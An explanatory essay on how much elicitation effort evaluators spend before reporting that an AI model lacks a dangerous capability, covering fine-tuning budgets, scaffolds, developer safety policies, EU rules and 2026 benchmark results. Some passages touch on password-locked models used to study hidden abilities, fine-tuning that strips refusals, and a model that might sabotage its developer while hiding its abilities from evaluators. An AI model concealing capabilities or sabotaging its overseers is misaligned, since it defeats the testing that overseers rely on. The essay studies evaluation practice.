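# How much effort before saying a model cannot: fine-tuning budgets in capability evaluations and what they assume about latent ability

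## What does it mean to report that a model cannot do a task?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. Most of the models tested are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The evaluator, who may work for the developer, a government institute or an outside organisation, gives the model a set of tasks, scores the results and draws a conclusion. Much of the public interest in these tests concerns dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish.

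A model's score depends on how hard the evaluator tries. A model may fail a problem when given only the question, but solve it with a calculator, ten attempts, or extra training on similar problems. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, says that without this work evaluators may badly underestimate both the model and what a skilled or malicious user could get out of it. Elicitation can take an afternoon or months. If the model still hasn't done the task when the evaluator stops, she reports that it cannot. The value of her report depends on how much elicitation she did, and many reports don't say how much was done.

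### What evaluators vary

Evaluators can vary four things: the prompt, the software around the model, the amount of computing it uses at run time, and, through fine-tuning, the model's parameters.

An evaluator can change the prompt, the text that the model receives, by rewording the question, putting a few solved examples in front of it, or telling the model to reason step by step before answering. None of this requires training the model, and anyone who can send it a message can do it. It does take staff time and give the model more text to process. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used other researchers' results to estimate how much extra training computing would have improved results as much as techniques like these. Step-by-step prompting made answers about ten times as expensive to produce, and on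 many benchmarks it improved results as much as a more than ninefold increase in training computing would have. Those figures are for 2023 models. Many newer models have a built-in reasoning mode, which the evaluator has to remember to switch on.

*Scaffolding* is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, retries or a way to divide work among several copies. A scaffold for a hacking test might let the model type commands into a terminal, read the output and try again. This too requires only the ability to query the model, but an engineer has to build the scaffold, debug it and fit it to the task, so the main constraint is often time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot build custom scaffolds or rerun failed tests. The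 outside evaluators who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release had one week. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

An evaluator can use more computing at run time by letting the model write longer chains of reasoning, or by letting it answer many times and keeping the best or most common answer. Repeated attempts can get expensive. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists a price for Astra of $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so an attempt of 100,000 tokens costs $4 in output, and a hundred such attempts at each of 200 tasks cost $80,000. Extra attempts also do not always help. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's model gpt-oss answer biology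 questions many times and took the most common answer, but its scores did not improve.

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters (the numbers set by training, also called weights) by training it further on material from the task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations, so somebody must be able to do the task and write it out. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and is rewarded for those that score better, so the evaluator only needs to recognise a good result. Either method can miss an ability that the model has. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, note that a model under reinforcement learning may never produce a good attempt, which leaves nothing to reward. Supervised fine-tuning may need more demonstrations than the evaluator has, or what the model learns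 may not carry over to new problems.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computing for fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the computing for the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They cite about $50 million for the computing that trained GPT-4, 1% of which is $500,000. Their estimate excludes labour, however, and a few thousand demonstrations by trained virologists would be expensive.

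Outside evaluators often lack the access they need to fine-tune a model. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access. Black-box access lets an evaluator send queries and read the outputs, which is enough for prompts, scaffolds and repeated attempts. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and the ability to fine-tune on one's own data. White-box access gives full access to the internals and lets the evaluator choose the mathematical objective for fine-tuning. Outsiders often get only black-box access, partly because developers worry that more could leak trade secrets or help an attacker. Anyone can have white-box access to an open-weight model, because the developer publishes its parameters.

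Safety training teaches models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal on a test of dangerous knowledge gets the same score as ignorance. Evaluators therefore prefer to use a *helpful-only model*, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. The released gpt-oss scored 0.0 on one set of long-form biology questions because it declined to answer them. Wallace and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance and gave it practice in biology, and it outscored human experts on those questions. They attribute the model's gains on the biology tests partly to it no longer refusing and partly to it getting better at biology.

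### Why failure proves less than success

A report that a model cannot do a task claims that no combination of prompt, scaffold, compute and fine-tuning would get the model to do it. Researchers cannot test every combination, especially those that use methods not yet invented. Proving that a model can do the task takes only one combination that works.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but a failure sets no upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether the elicitation was as good as it could be. Their example from computer security shows how far a first result can understate a model's ability. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows in the test (a common bug in which a program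 writes past the end of the memory reserved for it). A later effort, Project Naptime, gave the same model a new scaffold, and it then exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

Saying that a model "can" do a task may mean either of two things, which Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish informally. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. If the task is to translate single words from French to English, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to imitate a professional translator but could not contain a French–English dictionary. An evaluator can observe whether a model exhibits a capability, but a model may also possess capabilities that would appear only under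 prompts nobody has found yet. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) uses the term "capability overhang" for abilities that the research community has not noticed. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition leaves out abilities that fine-tuning could easily bring out but prompts could not, so it suits concerns about people who can only query the model, not people who hold its weights.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a failed evaluation is not, on its own, strong evidence that the ability is missing. That seems right for the claim that a model cannot do a task at all, but too pessimistic for the claim that it cannot be made to do the task with a given amount of effort. A capable team that has failed for three months has some evidence about what a similar team could do in a week. Barnett and Thiergart allow that, where the worry is misuse by people, evaluators need only be better than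 the likely attackers at finding dangerous abilities. They doubt that current evaluations meet this standard, but an evaluation could meet it, and the standard is relative to an amount of effort.

### The required score and the elicitation budget

The sentence "the model cannot do this task" therefore leaves out two quantities. One is the *required score*, written δ: the performance at which the evaluator agrees to say that the model can do the task. A single solved problem shows that the model can solve that problem, so a verdict on a whole class of problems needs a pass mark. The other is the *elicitation budget*, written b: the total effort that the evaluator allows for elicitation, in whatever unit she states, such as examples, training steps, tokens, money or staff time. If S(b) is the best score she finds within the budget, she reports that the model cannot do the task when

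S(b) < δ

and that it can otherwise. As long as she keeps the best result so far, a larger budget never lowers S(b). More effort can turn "cannot" into "can" but not the other way round. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the score she found and the score that more or better elicitation would find.

Published research often does not report b. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that omits the elicitation conditions is a claim about one test configuration. It audited papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Of the articles on reasoning models examined in full text, 21.2% disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on or off, compared with 2.2% of abstracts. Yet an estimated 52.5% of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. The audit did not rerun any of the tests, so it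 does not show how many of the negative results would hold with better elicitation.

An invented example shows how the two quantities work together. Suppose a model scores 4% on a task with a simple prompt and 30% with tools and retries. Fine-tuning on 50 worked examples raises its score to 61%, and fine-tuning on 50,000 raises it to 85%. The evaluator has set the pass mark, δ, at 50%. The table shows her verdict at each budget, along with the verdicts under a lower and a higher pass mark.

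| Elicitation budget | Best score | Verdict if δ = 25% | Verdict if δ = 50% | Verdict if δ = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 4% | cannot | cannot | cannot |
| Tools and retries | 30% | can | cannot | cannot |
| Fine-tuning on 50 examples | 61% | can | can | cannot |
| Fine-tuning on 50,000 examples | 85% | can | can | can |

With δ at 50%, an evaluator who stops after tools and retries reports that the model cannot do the task. A colleague who goes on to write 50 examples, perhaps a few days' work for a specialist, reports that it can. Both tested the same model, and neither made a mistake. The elicitation gap in the first evaluator's result is 31 percentage points relative to the 50-example run and 55 points relative to the 50,000-example run.

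The 85% may seem not to count, because fifty thousand examples could contain the skill itself, much as the dictionary in the prompt contained the translations. Someone who learns Portuguese through a year of lessons could not speak it beforehand. On this view, the last row describes a new model that the training produced and is little evidence about the one the evaluator set out to test. It is hard to say where bringing out an ability ends and teaching one begins, and how much the distinction matters here depends on δ. If δ is 50%, the verdict is "can" even without the last row, because 61% is already enough, but if δ is 80%, the verdict depends on whether that row counts. An evaluator concerned with misuse may not care about the distinction, since an attacker who can afford 50,000 examples ends up with the same dangerous model either way.

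### What developers do with a negative finding

Safeguards cost money and annoy customers, and the standard argument for doing without them is that a model has been found to lack a dangerous ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind would typically use its dangerous-capability evaluations to argue that a model is not capable enough for misuse to be plausible, and therefore needs no mitigations. The paper calls this an inability safety case, a safety case being a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe. It also notes that the argument is weak because a bad actor may put in much more effort than the company did. In the notation above, the attacker's b may be larger than the evaluator's.

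When a model lacks a dangerous capability, its safeguards can be considerably less restrictive. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its very capable Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, including filters for biology, cybersecurity and advanced AI development. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the filters fired on something like 5% of a user's ordinary queries. Users also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. The later Claude Opus 5 was weaker at offensive hacking and could not chain many exploits together as Mythos 5 could. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that its filters triggered 85% less often than Fable's.

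Developers sometimes keep safeguards in place after a negative finding and use the finding only to decide which level of danger to plan for. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, and the company kept its expanded biological filters in place. The negative finding on novel weapons is based partly on evidence that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had led to the same finding for that model. To the extent that the finding for Opus 5.5 depends on this comparison, it is only as reliable as the elicitation used to evaluate Mythos 5.1.

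Developers of open-weight models rely most heavily on negative findings, because they cannot filter or withdraw a model once others have copies. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of around seven figures in dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Across OpenAI's internal tests, the fine-tuned model performed worse than o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" danger threshold (in biology, meaningful help to novices in creating known threats). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that even robust fine-tuning had not brought the model to High. The finding contributed to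 the decision to release the weights. Wallace and colleagues were unusually explicit about the budget they assumed, and their finding does not cover an attacker with more money or a better training method.

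## Whose effort is the budget meant to match?

Rules on elicitation usually tie the budget to a *threat actor*, the person or group whose misuse of the model the evaluator is trying to anticipate. The budget should be at least as large as the effort that actor could put into the model. If the model still fails, the evaluator has some evidence that such an actor could not get it to do the task. That is a narrower claim than "the model cannot", but it is close to what a company needs to know when it decides on safeguards.

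Shah and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on Google DeepMind's approach to safety, concede that there is "no clear boundary about how much elicitation should be done". An evaluator can always build another scaffold or collect more examples. Shah and colleagues use the threat actor's effort as the stopping point and consider going well beyond it too conservative. An ability that no plausible attacker could bring out adds nothing to the risk of misuse, so a company that counted it would restrict its model for no benefit.

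This argument depends on the company knowing what the attacker can do, and an attacker's budget has several parts. A student with a chatbot account can spend a weekend rewording questions, but he cannot train the model. A criminal group that has stolen the weights can fine-tune them if it has someone who knows how. Money for computing does not replace a virologist who can write good demonstrations. The developer's evaluators have some advantages over both, since they know the model well and can use a helpful-only version. But they are one team with a few weeks, and thousands of people may try to misuse a released model for years. So an evaluator who is unsure how large *a* is has a reason to use a larger budget than her best guess of it.

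### Anthropic's move away from a fixed number

The first version of Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks, from September 2023, included using 1% of compute for elicitation in its testing method, according to the changelog of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). For GPT-4, that share would have been roughly $500,000. An outsider with access to the accounts could check whether the company had complied.

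However, a percentage of training compute is an odd measure of what an attacker can do, because the budget rises with the cost of the model, whoever the attacker is. If a model took $1 billion of compute to train, the same rule would give a budget of $10 million, more than most criminal groups could spend. The budget for a cheap model could be smaller than a determined hobbyist's. The percentage also leaves out expert labour, which may be the scarcer resource.

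In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the percentage with a requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries. Evaluators also had to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. The company explained that specific methods may become outdated as research advances. The new rule fit the concern about misuse better, but it did not specify how much work evaluators had to do.

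Anthropic (2026) also disclosed, in its log of policy changes, that some of its earlier evaluations fell short because they left out techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting (asking for step-by-step reasoning) and best-of-N (taking several answers and keeping the best). It thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. But anyone with a chatbot account can ask for step-by-step reasoning, so in this respect those evaluations did not match the effort of even an ordinary careful user.

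Anthropic has since dropped the requirement to match adversaries too. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, has no rule on elicitation effort. The policy does not set a compute share or require evaluators to fine-tune the model or use a helpful-only version. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic instead asks developers to make a "strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. The company writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It handles legal requirements in separate documents, so its staff may still work under more specific rules.

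Threat actors still appear in version 3.4's definitions of the dangerous capabilities. The threshold for known chemical and biological weapons is about helping people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. A model reaches the threshold for novel weapons if a well-resourced team, such as a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top universities, could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists.

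These two descriptions imply very different elicitation budgets. A graduate working alone may only write prompts and retry. A programme with millions of dollars could pay for extensive fine-tuning if it obtained the weights. Anthropic's industry recommendations for novel weapons cover stolen and modified weights, so a finding of "cannot" on novel weapons would need to be based on serious fine-tuning. The policy leaves that inference to the people who write the safety argument.

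Two of the policy's other thresholds do not fit the idea of matching an outside attacker's effort. One concerns AI systems that might carry out sabotage themselves, so the relevant effort is the model's own. A model that would sabotage its developer might also hide its abilities from evaluators. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

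The other threshold concerns the automation of AI research, where the user to match is the developer. A model can reach it in one way by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of 5. The definition of the capability therefore includes a budget. A model that could do all the research, but only at ten times the cost of the staff, would not meet this condition.

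### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) states more explicitly that evaluators should approximate the full capability that the adversary in the threat model could extract. They should use the model's strongest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses. How far they fine-tune depends on the access OpenAI expects to give, and the framework mentions fine-tuning for cases where the company will release the weights. Wallace and colleagues' tests of gpt-oss are an example of that last case.

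Skipping task-specific fine-tuning makes sense for a model that people can only query, as long as the weights stay secret. Someone who steals the weights could fine-tune the model, which the evaluators did not plan for. A finding of "cannot" based on prompts and scaffolds would then be weak evidence of what the thief could do.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the second version, quotes OpenAI as saying that it regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. The commentary also describes OpenAI's "Scalable Evaluations", which take few resources, and its "Deep Dives", which are more rigorous and run less often. So OpenAI accepts that either kind of test may wrongly show that a model cannot do something, but it does not say how much lower the pass mark should be to allow for this.

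The framework may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was revising the framework after its model Astra came close to the Critical threshold, the highest level of danger, in cybersecurity. OpenAI was still using the existing framework two weeks later, and none of the nine items dated 7 October to 9 November on its *Safety* news page is a new version. On 18 November the company published safeguards for research, internal use and release. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says they include training without internet access and a way to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. These safeguards are for containing a model, and evaluators would still need a rule on how hard to test it.

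Astra also shows how a verdict can change as a company keeps testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had gathered more evidence, run additional evaluations and concluded that Astra met the threshold. It found that Astra can discover and exploit unknown security flaws "with the right tools and access". That wording makes scaffolding part of the capability, so a test without good tools could not have shown that Astra lacked it.

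Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is built around Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without further safeguards could pose a severe risk. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the framework, it planned "early warning evaluations" to show when a model was approaching one of these levels. Google DeepMind (2025) kept these evaluations as the core of a broader risk assessment. Version 3.1 (Google DeepMind, 2026), published on 17 April, added a further set of levels called Tracked Capability Levels.

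Version 2.0 of the framework, from February 2025, committed evaluators to giving the model appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations, so that they would test the kind of system people were likely to build with it. This target differs slightly from the threat actor in Shah and colleagues' paper, because legitimate developers may build better scaffolds than attackers do, and attackers can then copy them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, describes that version as an improvement overall that still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

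### Safety margins and retesting

Even an evaluator who matches an attacker's current effort may miss something, and the model may become more capable after the evaluation. Companies have used two kinds of rule to deal with this. A safety margin requires them to act, for example by adding safeguards, when a model scores somewhat below the level they consider dangerous. A retesting rule limits how much a model can improve before it is tested again.

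Anthropic's 2023 policy combined the two. The company would retest after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months, with a sixfold buffer between the tested model and the danger level. *Effective compute* counts better algorithms as well as more computing, so tripling both the computing and the algorithmic efficiency gives a ninefold increase. If a test really showed that a model would stay below the danger level until its effective compute had grown sixfold, a retest at fourfold would leave a margin of 1.5 times.

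To apply a sixfold buffer, evaluators have to predict how a model with six times the effective compute would perform. Anthropic found that it could not do this with confidence. In 2024 it admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It dropped the sixfold figure and asked for a case that models were "sufficiently far" from the thresholds, which left the company to decide what distance was sufficient.

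Other companies chose different multiples. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. In the first version of its framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It is hard to see what evidence could have favoured two, four or six, since nobody knew how quickly dangerous abilities would appear as models grew.

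In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger for retesting but doubled the interval to six months. It had found that the three-month deadline led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. One round had finished three days late because the teams were still refining their elicitation. Frequent retesting and thorough elicitation require the same staff, so a strict retesting rule can reduce the budget for each test.

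Critics saw the change as a retreat. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary from the time, objected that the company now promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed or effective compute had grown more than fourfold. A promise to run a full assessment at least every six months would have been stronger.

Version 3.4 has no compute trigger. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It must also publish an analysis when it deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. Anthropic may well run new tests for these publications, but the policy does not require evaluators to repeat their elicitation on an older model when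 better scaffolds become available. The 2024 rule came closer to requiring this, because its six-month trigger counted improvements made after training.

### European rules and government guidance

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice, from July 2025, has the most detailed current rules on elicitation. The code is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include fine-tuning, scaffolding and extra computing at run time. At a minimum, they must match what the relevant misuse actors could realistically do, and give the model the kind of tools it will have when deployed.

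The chapter also says that evaluation teams should have adequate computing, staff and engineering support, as well as access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. The code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, which is a rare example of a current rule that puts a number on effort. But two people can do much less in 20 days than thirty can, so the figure limits how rushed an evaluation can be more than it fixes a budget.

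Signatories must leave a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. For their most capable models, they must update their report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The code's two standards for effort can differ. State-of-the-art elicitation by a leading laboratory may go far beyond what a novice could do, and on Shah and colleagues' view a test at that level would be too conservative for a threat involving only novices. The code still treats the attacker's effort as a minimum. That seems safer when the evaluator does not know who will attack, but it makes a finding that the model can do a task harder to interpret. The evaluator would need to report the budget at which the model succeeded before anyone could say which attackers had become more dangerous.

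Government guidance, such as the AI Security Institute's guide to elicitation experiments, also starts from the people who might misuse a model. In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued a second draft of its guidance on misuse, asking developers to identify the likely threat actors and what they might attempt. Developers are not required to follow either document.

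The table compares the three company policies and the European code. Google DeepMind's entries are marked where a rule comes from an earlier version or from the 2025 paper.

| Rule | Whose effort evaluators should match | Fine-tuning, helpful-only versions and resources | Safety margin | When to assess again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | No rule; the thresholds describe actors | No rule and no figure | No fixed margin | Risk Report every 3–6 months; extra analysis for significantly more capable or riskier models |
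| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | The adversary in the threat model | A version that almost never refuses; fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the weights; no figure | No fixed margin; results count as a lower bound | New or updated deployments that might reach a threshold |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | The threat actor (2025 paper) | Scaffolding and other augmentations (version 2.0) | Warning as a model approaches a critical level | Often enough to give notice before that level (2024) |
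| EU code of practice, safety chapter (July 2025) | Relevant misuse actors, as a minimum | Fine-tuning among the listed techniques; helpful-only version if one exists; 20 business days for most evaluations | Required, with no fixed size | Updated report at least every six months for the most capable models |

### A legal line between one model and another

A rule that calls for fine-tuning assumes that the fine-tuned model is still the model under test. European regulators face a similar question when a company modifies somebody else's general-purpose model, because they need to know whether the company has become a *provider* with legal duties of its own. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give an indicative threshold, under which the company becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the computing used to train the original model.

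The guideline uses the share of computing as a sign of how much the model has changed. A customer becomes responsible for the result only if their changes take more than one third of the original training compute; below that, the model is still treated as the original developer's product. By this standard, almost any fine-tuning for elicitation leaves the model the same, since Davidson and colleagues estimate that it rarely takes even 1% of the original compute. For a model with $50 million of training compute, the legal threshold would be about $17 million, more than thirty times the $500,000 that Anthropic's old 1% rule would have required.

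This is a reasonable way to assign paperwork, because regulators can estimate compute more easily than they can measure changes in ability. It would be a poor test of whether evaluators had taught the model something new. Fine-tuning that uses little compute can remove a model's refusals and make it far more useful to an attacker, while a long run that uses much more may add little. A company could stay well below one third and still give the model skills it had lacked.

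### How much outsiders can check

A duty to match the attacker is only useful to outsiders if they can find out whether the company has done so. Many developers do not mention elicitation in their policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the model evaluator METR, found that seven companies' policies addressed it: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. The comparison also discusses the policies of Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA, but does not include them in that list. Anthropic's inclusion fits its 2024 policy better than version 3.4.

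*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A policy combining the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54% overall but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the four areas. This suggests that the companies could not fix their weaknesses there just by copying one another. The study predates the 2026 revisions by Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it measured what companies had promised, which may differ from what their evaluators do.

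All twelve companies in the study scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A promise to match an adversary's effort has the same problem. Two evaluators could read it in good faith, imagine different adversaries and choose very different budgets. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A regulator could more easily show that a company had missed a 1% target than that it had imagined too weak an adversary.

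Companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing their fine-tuning budgets. Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to document the evaluations of each model covered, their results and other relevant evidence. These requirements do not mention staff time, computing or the number of fine-tuning examples, so a report could satisfy the policy without giving the budget behind a claim that a model cannot do something. Anthropic may also redact details of its training methods, but must disclose that it has done so. External reviewers could help because they would see a fuller version and could comment on whether it contained enough information. The policy requires external review when a significantly redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, or when the trust that helps oversee the company requests it.

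## How much does the verdict change with the effort spent?

Publishing a budget matters only if results depend on effort. In several 2026 tests that ran one model at more than one level of effort, the results changed a great deal, though not on every kind of task. Most of these tests varied the money, the computing or the software around the model without changing its parameters.

### Open mathematics problems at $300 each

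Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, picked the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. The model must write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. It works alone and offline, with mathematical software and a library of papers. It gets one attempt per problem, and each attempt ends after the model has spent $300 or worked for 72 hours.

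Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested five models this way. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and the other four models solved none. Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247, so it would have solved none with a $200 cap.

A pricing problem also showed what a higher cap would have done. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch metered its spending at an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the failed attempts really cost $545 to $572 each. Astra also solved a third problem, disproving a conjecture from 1931 that is probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems. That solution cost $405, so they left it out of the score. The same run therefore gives two solutions at $300 and three at about $550. The comparison isn't perfect, because Astra could see the meter, which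 showed about $160 when it had really spent $300. It might have worked differently with the right figure.

Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and changes to the software. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at a total cost of over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. The benchmark run had cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. Astra solved its original two problems in every attempt, but solved two of the new ones in only one attempt out of three, at $363 and $617. At that rate, an evaluator who tried one of them once would probably have reported that Astra could not solve it.

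Most of the remaining problems got two to five attempts each, and all 172 attempts failed. This is fairly good evidence that Astra could not solve these problems reliably at these budgets, but weaker evidence that it could never solve them. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt will still fail three times in a row about 30% of the time.

The requirement to write proofs in Lean also lowers the scores. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures earlier in the year, its argument was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines. A model could find a correct argument and run out of money while formalizing it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's running record, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI.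 That count doesn't measure what Astra could do with more money, but it does show that within two months the share of such problems within reach of AI was higher than 3%.

### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported Astra's results in two *harnesses*, or scaffolds. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for Astra. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, which OpenAI calls compaction.

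ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
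| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning off in the Provider Adapter harness than at maximum effort in the Standard one. Spending was also a poor measure of effort. In the Standard harness, the cheapest run scored highest and the most expensive scored only 35.2%. A report that gave only a dollar figure would leave out most of what determined the score.

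OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the likely cause two months earlier, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model is better than an outside benchmark suggests, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra show a gap in the same direction.

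ARC Prize will go on reporting both figures because the Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness tests how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. For a claim that a model cannot do something, the Provider Adapter figure is usually more relevant, since customers can turn on the same features. Scores from different harnesses are not comparable, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra's score on the Standard harness was 62.7%.

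### Token budgets in hacking tests

In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how models' success rates change when they get more tokens. AISI and the security firm Irregular gave older and newer models private hacking tasks with unusually large budgets, 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's tests and 1,000 turns in Irregular's. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the extra tokens.

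At the 50-million limit, these attempts cost AISI around $10 each on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. An evaluator pays more in total because she has to repeat the attempts over many tasks, while an attacker may care about only one target.

AISI's later analysis, *More compute, more capability*, converts success rates into *time horizons*. A model's 80% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, the horizon on hacking tasks was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. One simulated attack on a network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

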